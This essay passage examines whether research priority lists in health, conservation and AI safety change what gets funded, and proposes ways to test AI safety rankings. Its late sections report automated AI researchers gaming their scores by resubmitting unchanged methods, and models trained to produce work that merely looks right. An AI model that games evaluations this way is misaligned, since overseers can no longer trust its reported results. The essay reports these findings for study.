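Neither the IAPS survey nor the MIT Delphi study included a plan to measure its impact. Such a plan is hard to write because a funder who pays for a study of a listed question might have paid for it anyway. For example, the autism partnership's Top 10 included a question about employment, and the charity Autistica responded by extending an internship scheme for autistic people to more companies and collecting data on the results. But *More than a Top 10* (Staley and Crowe, 2019) reports that Autistica had already started work on employment with Deutsche Bank. The list may have sped up the expansion or just coincided with it.

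A convincing test would compare listed questions with questions that narrowly missed the list, before and after publication:

effect of listing = change in research on listed questions − change in research on near misses

Suppose funders paid for four studies a year on the five lowest-ranked questions in a Top 10 and three a year on the five questions that just missed the list. After publication, the numbers rise to nine and six. A before-and-after count would attribute five extra studies a year to the list, but the questions that just missed it also gained three, so the effect of listing is two studies a year.

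Questions ranked just above and just below the cutoff for a priority list make a fair comparison because another panel would have put some of them on the other side. The James Lind Alliance publishes its whole shortlist, so researchers can find the near misses. But publishing the shortlist may also draw research to the near misses, which would hide part of the effect of being listed. If a funder only moves money from near misses to listed questions, the comparison counts that money twice, as a gain for the listed questions and a loss for the near misses.

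Few studies come close to testing whether ranked priorities change what gets funded and studied. Crowe and colleagues compared priorities with trials that researchers had mostly planned before the lists existed, and the ten-year review of the conservation horizon scan gave results only for the issues the scan had chosen.

### Counting grants

*Does Current United Kingdom Childhood Cancer Research Address the James Lind Alliance* (Bish, Gibson and colleagues, 2026) is one of the few counts of funded projects. It concerns a children's cancer partnership whose final workshop chose ten of the 23 questions it considered. Bish and colleagues asked 63 British funders for their childhood cancer grants from January 2020 to July 2025. Twenty-seven sent data, and the researchers searched the databases of three more. They matched 452 grants, worth nearly £113 million, to the 23 questions.

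Five questions (22 per cent) had no grants. One of them, how to make being in hospital a better experience, was in the Top 10, and children had ranked it first in their own workshop. The other four, which had missed the Top 10, were about the move to adult services, staff wellbeing, the long-term effects of additional medicines such as painkillers, and life with a tube in a vein for treatment. 365 grants (81 per cent) addressed the top question, how to find effective and kinder treatments.

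All 452 childhood cancer grants matched at least one of the partnership's questions. But a funder's claim that all its research addressed those questions would mean little, because the top question covers almost any laboratory work on a new cancer drug.

The published figures also allow a rough comparison with the near misses. The table shows the three broad questions on treatment, causes and relapse separately, as these would attract many grants even if unlisted.

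| | Treatment, causes and relapse | Other seven in the Top 10 | Thirteen that missed the Top 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions with at least one grant | 3 of 3 | 6 of 7 | 9 of 13 |
| Average number of grants per question | 161 | 7.9 | 3.8 |
| Average funding per question | £40.1 million | £1.2 million | £0.9 million |

These averages count a grant in full towards every question it matches. The seven narrower Top 10 questions had, on average, about twice as many grants as the near misses but only about a third more money. Chance could explain some of this. If the five questions without grants were scattered at random among the 23, the Top 10 would contain one or none of them about a quarter of the time. The list also can't have caused the whole difference, because the count starts in 2020, when the partnership was just beginning to collect questions. Patients and clinicians may have voted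 for some topics that researchers already thought important.

People may act on a question even if it receives no grants. The examples given with the hospital question include better food, internet access and toys, which a hospital manager could provide without waiting for a study.

After the partnership ended, representatives of 16 funders met to discuss the results. They thought their organisations were largely funding what ought to be funded. Funders who are satisfied with their spending have little reason to change it because of a list, and this may explain weak uptake better than ignorance of the priorities does.

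The charity Marie Curie came closer to a before-and-after comparison. It took part in a partnership on palliative and end-of-life care that reported in 2015, and compared the resulting questions with a 2014 database of British research grants. Of 83 questions, 15 had little or no funding. The top priority, how to provide care outside working hours, was the second lowest funded of the Top 10. Marie Curie then invited proposals on the neglected priorities. According to Bish and colleagues, a repeat of the exercise in 2023 found that some funding had followed. The top priority was still only ninth of 11 for direct funding, although the amount of research may have grown. Without figures for comparable questions that were not on the list, nobody can say how much of any growth was due to the partnership.

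### What organisers and researchers report

Staley and Crowe interviewed 20 people in April and May 2019, and Staley and colleagues used the same interviews for their 2020 article. Thirteen interviewees had led a partnership, three were patients, three were researchers who had worked with a Top 10, and one managed research funding. Between them they knew 25 partnerships.

No interviewee described a researcher changing plans to take up a listed question or dropping a topic because it was not listed. Researchers tended to cite a Top 10 in support of a study they already wanted to do. But one researcher kept the list beside her while she wrote a grant application, because it persuaded her that the work was worth the effort.

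The sample was only three researchers, all of whom had chosen to use a list. Staley and Crowe had also worked with the Alliance for years and took advice from its staff on whom to interview. Any resulting bias would probably favour the partnerships, so the finding that none of the researchers had changed course is more believable than it would be in a study by critics.

The strongest examples of influence come from charities with money to spend. The MS Society, a British charity for people with multiple sclerosis, used its Top 10 to choose the few areas where it thought it could make the most difference. It put just over £1 million into a trial of the drug simvastatin that cost about £5 million. The other funders included the NIHR and an American charity. The MS Society's research director said the investment would have been very difficult to justify if the topic had not been a top priority.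 She may have overstated the list's importance, but she was describing a decision her own organisation made.

Another of the Society's priorities, finding out which early treatment works best, needed more work before it was funded. One researcher was interested in the question but wanted help from people with other expertise. The Society formed a working group and paid for a literature review, which suggested that outcomes differed between treatments. The group designed a trial but failed to get funding in Britain. It then adapted the proposal with American researchers and won about $10 million from the Patient-Centered Outcomes Research Institute (PCORI), an American funder. Publishing the question would probably not have been enough, since the trial also needed a review, a team and a second application.

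In eye research, a partnership brought together more than 40 organisations. Four charities later formed a group to work on the partnership's top question about age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of sight loss, and paid for a small team to pursue it.

### Why some lists had no effect

Some priority lists had no organisation to promote them. Cellulitis, a skin infection, can complicate many other conditions, but no charity is devoted to it. The professor who led the cellulitis partnership had also led one on eczema, where the Eczema Society could carry on the work. The cellulitis priorities had less influence because too few people kept promoting them. In other partnerships, steering groups were exhausted by the time they agreed a Top 10, and the money had often run out.

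Disagreement about the subject was another obstacle. Seven years after the Lyme disease partnership, no British research had addressed its priorities. Researchers in Norway and the Netherlands were more interested, and one of them adopted the Top 10 instead of running a new exercise.

Some funders called for proposals on listed topics but received few or poor applications because researchers lacked the skills or the interest. One funder wrote a call without consulting the partnership and worded it so badly that nobody could design a project to answer it. Staley and Crowe add in their slides on the project that lists fared worse when their questions did not seem new or fashionable.

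The meaning of a question could change after the workshop too. A partnership on young people's mental health wanted to know how parenting styles affect treatment. Funders repeatedly thought this meant the effects of parents' own mental illness, which researchers had already studied. In another case, the NIHR asked for a survey of how health services help disabled children with continence. Parents working with the applicants pointed out that the survey would miss what families do at home. The applicants added families to the survey and won the grant, and two parents became co-investigators.

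Earlier partnerships dealt only with treatments, and one leader said their precisely framed questions were almost ready to fund. Later partnerships cover care, diagnosis and causes, and their broader questions need more work before a funder can use them.

### Conservation's 100 questions

In 2008, conservation scientists and practitioners met to choose 100 questions whose answers would do most to protect the world's wildlife, and they published the list in 2009. *Ten-year assessment of the 100 priority questions for global biodiversity conservation* (Jucker, Wintle and colleagues, 2018) measured how relevant the questions still seemed and how much research had addressed them.

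To measure relevance, they asked 222 people to rate ten randomly chosen questions each from 1 to 10, which gave about 22 ratings per question. They gave more weight to ratings from people who knew the topic, though this hardly changed the results. To measure effort, they counted review papers published since 2009. Their searches returned 23,611 reviews. They checked the titles and abstracts of 6,934 and judged that 2,142 addressed the question they were searching for. They counted reviews because there were too many original studies to check, and because the two counts were closely correlated across the questions (0.97).

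Jucker and colleagues called a question neglected if it ranked in the top half of the list for relevance and the bottom half for effort. Twenty-one questions qualified, many of them about rivers, lakes and wetlands, whether conservation measures work, or how education and economic growth affect people's relationship with nature. Over the previous five years, scientists had published 72 per cent more papers on conserving marine life than on conserving freshwater life. Questions about climate change scored high for both relevance and effort.

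The study defines neglect relative to the other questions, so the count of 21 does not show how well conservation scientists have responded to the list. If every question had received ten times as much research, the same questions would still have fallen below the middle. The correlation between relevance and effort was 0.29, and a link that weak would put about 20 of any 100 questions in the neglected group. The study is therefore more useful for identifying neglected topics than for judging how many there are.

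The weak link between relevance and effort could mean that researchers work hardest on what matters most. Familiarity could also explain it, because respondents rated topics they knew well as more relevant, and people are more likely to know heavily studied topics. Questions on technology, such as nanotechnology and genetically modified organisms, scored lowest for both familiarity and relevance. Jucker and colleagues suspect that respondents underrated these questions because they didn't know the subjects.

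The study has no figures for the years before 2009 and doesn't compare the listed questions with those the 2008 workshop rejected, so it can't show whether the list changed anyone's research. The best clue comes from the list's citations. Of the 229 it had by July 2016, 70 (31 per cent) used it to justify research on one of its topics. Health researchers also use a Top 10 to justify studies, often ones they had already planned.

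### Getting funders to act

Staley and colleagues found that including funders in the process was not enough to secure their support for a list, though organisers often hope it will be. Some partnerships invited outside funders to meetings or borrowed their offices, but the people who came did not always control the budget. One leader twice sent the Top 10 to a senior staff member at a funder, and later heard that the person had never seen it. The funding manager in the study said funders' staff should watch the process once or twice, but that their time was better spent afterwards, working out with the partnership what each priority meant.

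Funders' own plans also limit which priorities they take up. The same manager described the Alliance's lists as one source among many, and some topics fell outside the organisation's remit. Charities that both led a partnership and funded research had fewer such obstacles, since they could write the Top 10 into their strategy and report on it to their trustees. But a charity is likely to start a partnership on a subject it already wants to fund, so it might have funded some of the same research anyway.

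WHO consulted funders only after it had finished setting priorities in five CHNRI exercises on the main causes of child deaths. In 2009 it invited 40 representatives of funding organisations to Geneva. Rudan, who coordinated the meeting, reports that 16 of them agreed to judge the 50 leading priorities anonymously. They ranked the ten priorities in each set by how likely their agency was to fund them, and divided an imaginary $100 among the ten. The amounts ranged from $2.50 to $20.10, compared with $10 each under an even split. The funders' preferences often differed from those of the researchers, and none of the funders promised any real money.

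Rudan concludes that organisers should involve funders early and consider adding "attractiveness to funders" as a criterion. This would probably raise the share of listed ideas that get funded. But part of the increase would come from listing what funders already wanted to support, so a higher share would not prove that the exercise had changed their spending. Funders can take part early without this problem if they set aside a sum in advance and let the panel choose the questions.

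Some funders now tie money to the priority lists. The NIHR keeps a call open for studies based on the Alliance's priorities. Charities have issued calls on single topics, or asked on their application forms which priority a project addresses. Parkinson's UK, Marie Curie and other charities found that several of their partnerships had raised incontinence, a symptom that no single charity regarded as its own. They held a joint workshop and agreed to include the topic in later calls.

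Funders can easily count how many researchers tick a box to say their project addresses a listed priority, but researchers have a reason to tick it. One leader said the priorities were so broad that almost any research in the field would meet one of them. Staley and colleagues found that funders were unsure how reviewers checked such claims. None of the charities had decided to fund only listed priorities. One leader wanted projects on listed priorities to be chosen over unlisted ones that scored somewhat higher. Others worried about missing promising science that patients had never heard of. For instance, patients with hearing loss asked mostly about hearing aids, while researchers knew of other treatments in development.

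A funder could set how much weight a priority list gets, and measure the list's influence, by adding a stated bonus to the scores of proposals that address it. For example, reviewers could score proposals out of 100, and the funder could add five points when an independent reader confirms that a proposal addresses a listed question. Ranking the proposals again without the bonus would show which projects were funded because of the list. This would miss proposals that researchers wrote because of the bonus, but it would be more reliable than a count of ticked boxes.

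Outsiders cannot do this calculation for the largest funders. *Identifying Common Patient‐Oriented Priorities for Child and Adolescent Health Research and Care*, a 2025 review, says that big funders in Britain, Canada and the United States do not appear to report what share of their research addresses patients' priorities. The review also says that PCORI, which funds patient-centred research, has an annual budget of at most about 1.3 per cent of what the US National Institutes of Health spends on research. Even if PCORI followed priority lists closely, it would change only a small part of American medical research.

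### How to test the AI safety rankings

Like the early partnerships, the organisers of the four AI safety exercises published their results and hoped someone would act on them. It is too soon for a follow-up like Marie Curie's, but researchers could record a baseline now.

The RAND and Irregular ranking already has a baseline, because Gekker and colleagues counted the existing efforts on each project. Repeating the count in two years would show whether work had grown faster on the top projects than on those just below. Irregular's own projects would need a separate count, since the company sells some of the services on the list and might have expanded them without the ranking.

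To test whether the IAPS survey changed what gets funded and studied, researchers could compare the growth in papers and grants on its 15 most promising areas with the growth on the next 15. A before-and-after count alone would be misleading, because the field grew so fast, by Silva's counts, that research on almost every listed area would have increased without the ranking.

The inconsistency in the published top 15 also offers a small natural experiment. If appearing on the list attracts money, the two areas that O'Brien and colleagues printed in error should gain funding relative to the two they left out. Four areas are too few for a firm answer, and one of the two printed in error, multi-agent safety, has an extra advantage because the report separately recommends multi-agent test environments.

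A funder's statement that it used a ranking does not show that the ranking changed its decisions. The UK AI Security Institute, for example, chooses its own priority areas, so it could cite an expert ranking that agreed with its existing plans. It could provide better evidence by recording its provisional choices before reading the ranking, then publishing what it changed and why.

The effects of a ranking are harder to track in AI companies, because their staff may run an experiment it suggested and never publish it. A year after the 2026 Singapore text, its organisers could ask contributors from AI companies how many projects their teams had started, enlarged or dropped because of it, and publish only the totals. Some would probably give the text too much credit, since they helped to write it, so the question about dropped projects would be the most informative. Staley and colleagues found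 no researcher who had dropped a topic because it was missing from a list.

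## Why the methods may not carry over to AI safety

AI safety has few experts without a stake in the results and no group that quite matches patients. Organisers can partly work around both problems. Five other differences come from the subject itself.

### No common unit of harm

Health researchers can compare a disease that kills with one that disables because they have a common unit, the disability-adjusted life year (DALY). One DALY is the loss of one year of healthy life:

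DALYs = years of life lost to early death + (cases × disability weight × years each case lasts)

The disability weight runs from 0 for full health to 1 for a state as bad as death. Researchers have set the weights largely by asking members of the public to compare pairs of health problems. Suppose one disease kills one person 45 years early, while another leaves 90 people with a condition weighted 0.1 for five years each. Each disease causes 45 DALYs, so a funder can value preventing them equally.

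AI safety research also aims to prevent harms that this unit does not cover, such as the loss of rights and harm from events that have never happened. Saeri and colleagues tried to rate ten kinds of harm on one five-level scale, but left open how many deaths would be equivalent to systematic voter suppression. Their top level includes both more than a million deaths and permanent authoritarian rule, though they say that such rule might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths. Raising the financial threshold for a catastrophe also left a gap in the scale, since a loss of $50 billion is too large for "severe" and too small for "catastrophic".

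Any scale that puts deaths and money on the same level implies an exchange rate between them. The table shows this rate at three thresholds, assuming that "severe" on the Delphi scale starts at 100 deaths, because the level below it ends at 99 casualties.

| Threshold | Deaths | Financial loss | Implied loss per death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi study, "severe" | 100 | $100 million | $1 million |
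| Delphi study, "catastrophic" | 1 million | $100 billion | $100,000 |
| IAPS survey, "severe harm" | 100 | $10 billion | $100 million |

The IAPS rate is 1,000 times the rate at the top of the Delphi scale, though probably neither team meant to put a dollar value on a life. A wave of AI fraud that cost $5 billion and killed nobody would therefore be "severe" in the Delphi study but too small to count in the IAPS survey.

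Another problem is that averaging the levels treats the step from 4 to 5 as equal to the step from 1 to 2. A risk that is certain to cause "substantial" harm scores 3, and so does a risk with equal chances of negligible and catastrophic harm. But the first would cause at most 99 casualties, while the second would cause an average of at least 500,000 deaths. Similarly, dangerous capabilities and competitive dynamics tied on 3.49 at the top of the Delphi ranking, but the panel gave dangerous capabilities a 21.5 per cent chance of catastrophe and competitive dynamics 16.6 per cent. If a catastrophe meant a million deaths, that gap would mean 49,000 expected deaths.

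However, most priority-setting methods do not use DALYs either. The James Lind Alliance, the CHNRI method and the conservation scan all leave the weighing of different harms to the people who vote or score. Only value-of-information analysis strictly needs a single unit for measuring them.

Organisers who want a common scale for comparing harms could build it the way health researchers built disability weights. Saeri and colleagues propose a separate Delphi study to agree on the levels of harm, and its panel could compare pairs of outcomes, such as 1,000 deaths and the theft of a whole country's medical records. This would probably work for familiar harms but less well for human extinction, where the answer depends on how much people value generations not yet born. More discussion is unlikely to settle that disagreement, and averaging people's answers would hide it. A funder can avoid the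 problem by ranking research separately for each kind of harm and deciding openly how to split the budget between them.

### Lists that age quickly

O'Brien and colleagues warn that survey results "can become quickly outdated". They began consulting experts in late October 2024 and published in May 2025. In January 2025, while their survey was still open, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. O'Brien and colleagues say the safety problems of such models were among the problems that emerged too late for their list.

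The Delphi study took about nine months from its first round to publication, and a James Lind Alliance partnership usually takes 12 to 18 months. Estimates in Casper and Mindermann put models anyone can download 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones. A partnership could therefore begin when only a few companies' models posed a particular danger and finish after the public could download a model that posed it too.

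The two Singapore texts appeared about a year apart, and their specific priorities changed more than their headings did. In 2026, Casper and Mindermann gave new urgency to misuse, to open models that nearly match the best closed ones, and to AI systems that resist oversight. They report that new hacking abilities had raised the number of real vulnerabilities found in some critical software by more than 1,000 per cent. The 2026 text still kept all three headings from 2025 and added one. A funder can probably rely on a broad heading for several years, but on a specific priority for a much shorter time.

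Organisers can also work faster, as health researchers did during the COVID-19 pandemic. In March 2020, the Academy of Medical Sciences and the charity MQ surveyed the public about mental health and convened an expert panel. *The Lancet Psychiatry* published the resulting research priorities in mid-April. The surveys mainly asked people what worried them, and the experts turned their answers into research priorities. In an emergency, it was reasonable to rely on one panel's judgement, without the public vote on questions that a James Lind Alliance partnership holds.

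The Singapore organisers were almost as quick, publishing in July 2026 after a meeting on 18 and 19 May, though they did not rank anything. The time required is therefore a strong objection to an 18-month partnership but a weak one to priority setting in general. A fast exercise still needs enough raters, and the IAPS team did not find enough in more than two months of invitations and reminders.

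### Catastrophes that leave no trace

A drug trial compares patients who took the drug with patients who did not, so researchers learn whether the drug works. Nobody can make this comparison for a catastrophe that never happens. Safety research may have prevented it, or there may have been no danger.

The Delphi panel's estimates show how little a quiet period reveals. The panel put the chance of a catastrophe from dangerous capabilities by 2030 at 21.5 per cent if organisations carry on as now, and at about 12 per cent with countermeasures. Suppose a funder thinks it equally likely that the countermeasures work this well and that they do nothing. If five years pass without a catastrophe, the probability that they work becomes:

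0.88 ÷ (0.88 + 0.785) = 0.53

The funder has moved from 50 to 53 per cent, which is hardly a reason to change a budget.

Waiting for a failure would be more informative but far too dangerous. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, contrasts alignment research with physics. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible medium, the aether, and this mistake did little damage before an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905 forced them to give up the idea. Alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems behave as people intend, cannot put a powerful system where it could do serious harm just to see what it does. They instead use indirect evidence such as honesty tests, and if they read it too optimistically, a company could release a dangerous system before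 anyone notices the error.

Bowkis and colleagues list two parts of priority setting, steering a body of research and dividing resources between its branches, among the tasks on which human judgement is systematically flawed. They suggest the Delphi method as one way to improve judgement on these tasks, but expect such measures to be insufficient.

Medicine has less of an advantage over AI safety in measuring results than it seems. A trial shows whether a treatment works, but not whether the money would have done more good on another question, and few health priority-setting exercises have included any follow-up on their lists of priorities. Researchers can also count many AI harms, such as fraud, fabricated sexual images and hijacked AI agents, before and after a new safeguard, much as epidemiologists count infections before and after a vaccine.

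For the rarer and larger harms, organisers can at least test a panel's judgement of tractability. Bowkis and colleagues propose testing AI research agents on finished projects whose results the agents cannot have seen in training. Human panels could take a similar test by rating proposals for studies that are complete but unpublished. If a panel cannot tell which studies succeeded, a funder should give its tractability marks little weight. No such test exists for importance, because nobody can observe how bad an averted disaster would have been, so the objection still applies to that half of the promise score.

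### Research that also makes AI more capable

One IAPS respondent worried that the safety benefits of the top-ranked area, forecasting which abilities will emerge as models grow, could be offset by advances in dual-use capabilities, meaning abilities that can be used for harm as well as good. Regulators can use such forecasts to decide what to test for, but developers can also use them to decide which models are worth building. Respondents saw a similar problem in monitoring LLM agents, because it overlaps with surveillance, and wanted funders to favour monitoring outside direct government control.

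The IAPS form had no question about side effects. Respondents could have given an area a lower importance score because of them, but nothing prompted them to. The tractability question may make this worse, because an area where money brings rapid progress could produce its harms sooner as well as its benefits. Anyone can also read a published ranking, including companies looking for ways to make their models more powerful.

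Organisers could leave all such research off the list, but little practical research would then remain. Casper and Mindermann limit the Singapore text to work "focused on making AI more trustworthy rather than merely more powerful". Their wording allows for work that does both, and they describe progress on the reliability of AI agents as helping innovation as well as safety. For example, a company that stops its agents from obeying instructions hidden in web pages has a safer product that more customers will buy.

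A more workable answer is to ask about side effects directly. The CHNRI method lets organisers add a criterion, such as whether a project would reduce risk overall, and set a minimum score for it. Experts would disagree about some areas, and that disagreement would be useful to a funder.

Funders can also choose who does the work. The worried respondent suggested funding independent researchers and university laboratories and giving them access to the most advanced models. This keeps money from companies that might use it to speed up development, but those companies can still read the published results.

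Casper and Mindermann list work that rivals can share with little harm to themselves, such as risk thresholds, risk-management standards and ways to verify that others keep their promises. The list is a rough guide to safer topics, because a result that gives competitors almost no advantage probably does little to make AI more powerful. Together, these measures would reduce the danger of publishing a ranking but not remove it.

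### When AI systems do the research

Priority setting assumes that research takes up skilled people's scarce time. AI systems now do some of that research. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested how well such systems could mitigate ten known faults of AI models, including deception, flattery of users and giving in to harmful requests. Two of the three have Anthropic affiliations, and the AI systems they tested ran on Anthropic's own model, Claude Opus 4.8.

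For each fault, five automated researchers worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed a way to retrain a small model, ran the training for about half an hour on one processor, and received the model's scores on three to five benchmarks. They then shared their results and tried again. They were not allowed to train the model to copy a stronger model's behaviour, and Chen and colleagues rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities. For all ten faults, the leading method also improved results on a benchmark the researchers had never seen.

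Chen and colleagues compared these methods with 30 ideas from 28 people who had worked on technical AI safety for an average of two and a half years. The people's ideas covered seven of the ten faults, and the best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven. The automated researchers took 6.4 hours on average to get ahead. Each cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a person. Running five of them for 48 hours would cost about $960, excluding the processors that train the models, while one person's idea could cost up to $1,200 for eight hours' work.

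Chen and colleagues gave automated researchers a human researcher's idea to start from in 30 runs and let them choose their own direction in another 30. The two groups of runs performed about equally well. If this holds more widely, a funder gains little by having experts choose between methods for solving a well-defined problem, because automated researchers can try most of them.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison with people was uneven. The human researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the automated figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts and so includes some luck. Researchers from frontier companies who had more time might also have had stronger ideas.

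The tasks were also unusually suitable for automation, because people had already chosen the ten faults and built the benchmarks that an automated researcher needs to measure improvement. Methods optimised on only one benchmark did not generalise. When automation makes it easy to try many methods, the important decision therefore becomes which problem to measure and how, rather than which method to try. This supports the IAPS respondents' preference for research on testing, although they gave their ratings before such results existed.

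Automated researchers also don't spread their effort evenly. The same basic technique was used in 98 per cent of their methods for flattery and 95 per cent of those for power seeking, following the dominant approach in the published literature. When Chen and colleagues accepted only novel methods in two extra runs, the winning method did much better in a simulated audit for power seeking and worse for flattery. A funder who wants a field to explore neglected approaches will still have to ask for them.

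Even when ideas are easy to produce, the order in which a laboratory tests them matters if each test takes a long time. With ten processors, a laboratory can try 100 methods in five hours if each needs half an hour, but it needs ten weeks if each takes a week. Chen and colleagues expect some serious faults to appear only when AI agents work for days at a time, so tests for them will need many long runs. For such problems, computing power becomes the scarce resource that a panel should ration.

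Access to models matters as well. In a further test, an automated researcher running on Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours preparing training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. The resulting model scored 65 per cent on a safety audit, close to the 72 per cent scored by the version Anthropic released after full safety training. The gap in overall safety may be wider, because the audit covered only the ten faults and the automated researcher was trying to improve its audit score. Outsiders could not have run this experiment, because only Anthropic had the unfinished model. O'Brien and colleagues recommend that governments encourage companies to waive fees for poorer research groups and to let outside researchers study models before release. If automation continues to make labour cheaper, that recommendation may matter more than the ranking of the 105 areas.

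Someone also has to check the results. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4 per cent), mostly automated researchers resubmitting an unchanged method in the hope of getting a higher score by chance. Claude Opus 4.8 confirmed these cases, and it may have shared the blind spots of the researchers it was checking. Bowkis and colleagues expect mistakes in AI-generated research to be harder to spot than human ones, partly because training teaches models to produce work that looks right to human reviewers. They also warn that many AI-written studies may share one hidden error, so ten studies that agree may be little better evidence than one. As automation advances, they expect people to act more like a funding body, setting the direction and judging the results. Panels would then have fewer methods to rank, but more would depend on their choice of problems.

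The same shift makes older tractability ratings unreliable. At the rates Chen and colleagues paid, the $10 million in the IAPS question would buy about 67,000 hours of human work or 2.5 million hours of automated work, again before processor costs. The IAPS respondents could not have had the figure for automated work in mind. Some areas they marked as hard may now be easier, but only where a reliable benchmark exists.

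### Features that carry over

Several features of the health and conservation exercises carry over despite all five differences, because they concern how people give and combine judgements on any subject. Organisers can collect questions from outsiders before the rating starts, as the James Lind Alliance does, without needing a unit of harm or knowing how the research will turn out. A panel can score items privately before discussing them, with enough raters for each item, whether people or AI systems will do the research. Organisers can separate the scores of people who work in an area from everyone else's, which also helps when an area might make AI more capable and its researchers are slow to say so.

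The practice of keeping records also carries over. If a list includes its date, the full set of options and the reasons for each cut, the next panel can update it more easily by rescoring only what has changed. If organisers also publish the items that narrowly missed inclusion, others can later check whether the list altered anyone's spending, without knowing whether a catastrophe was averted.
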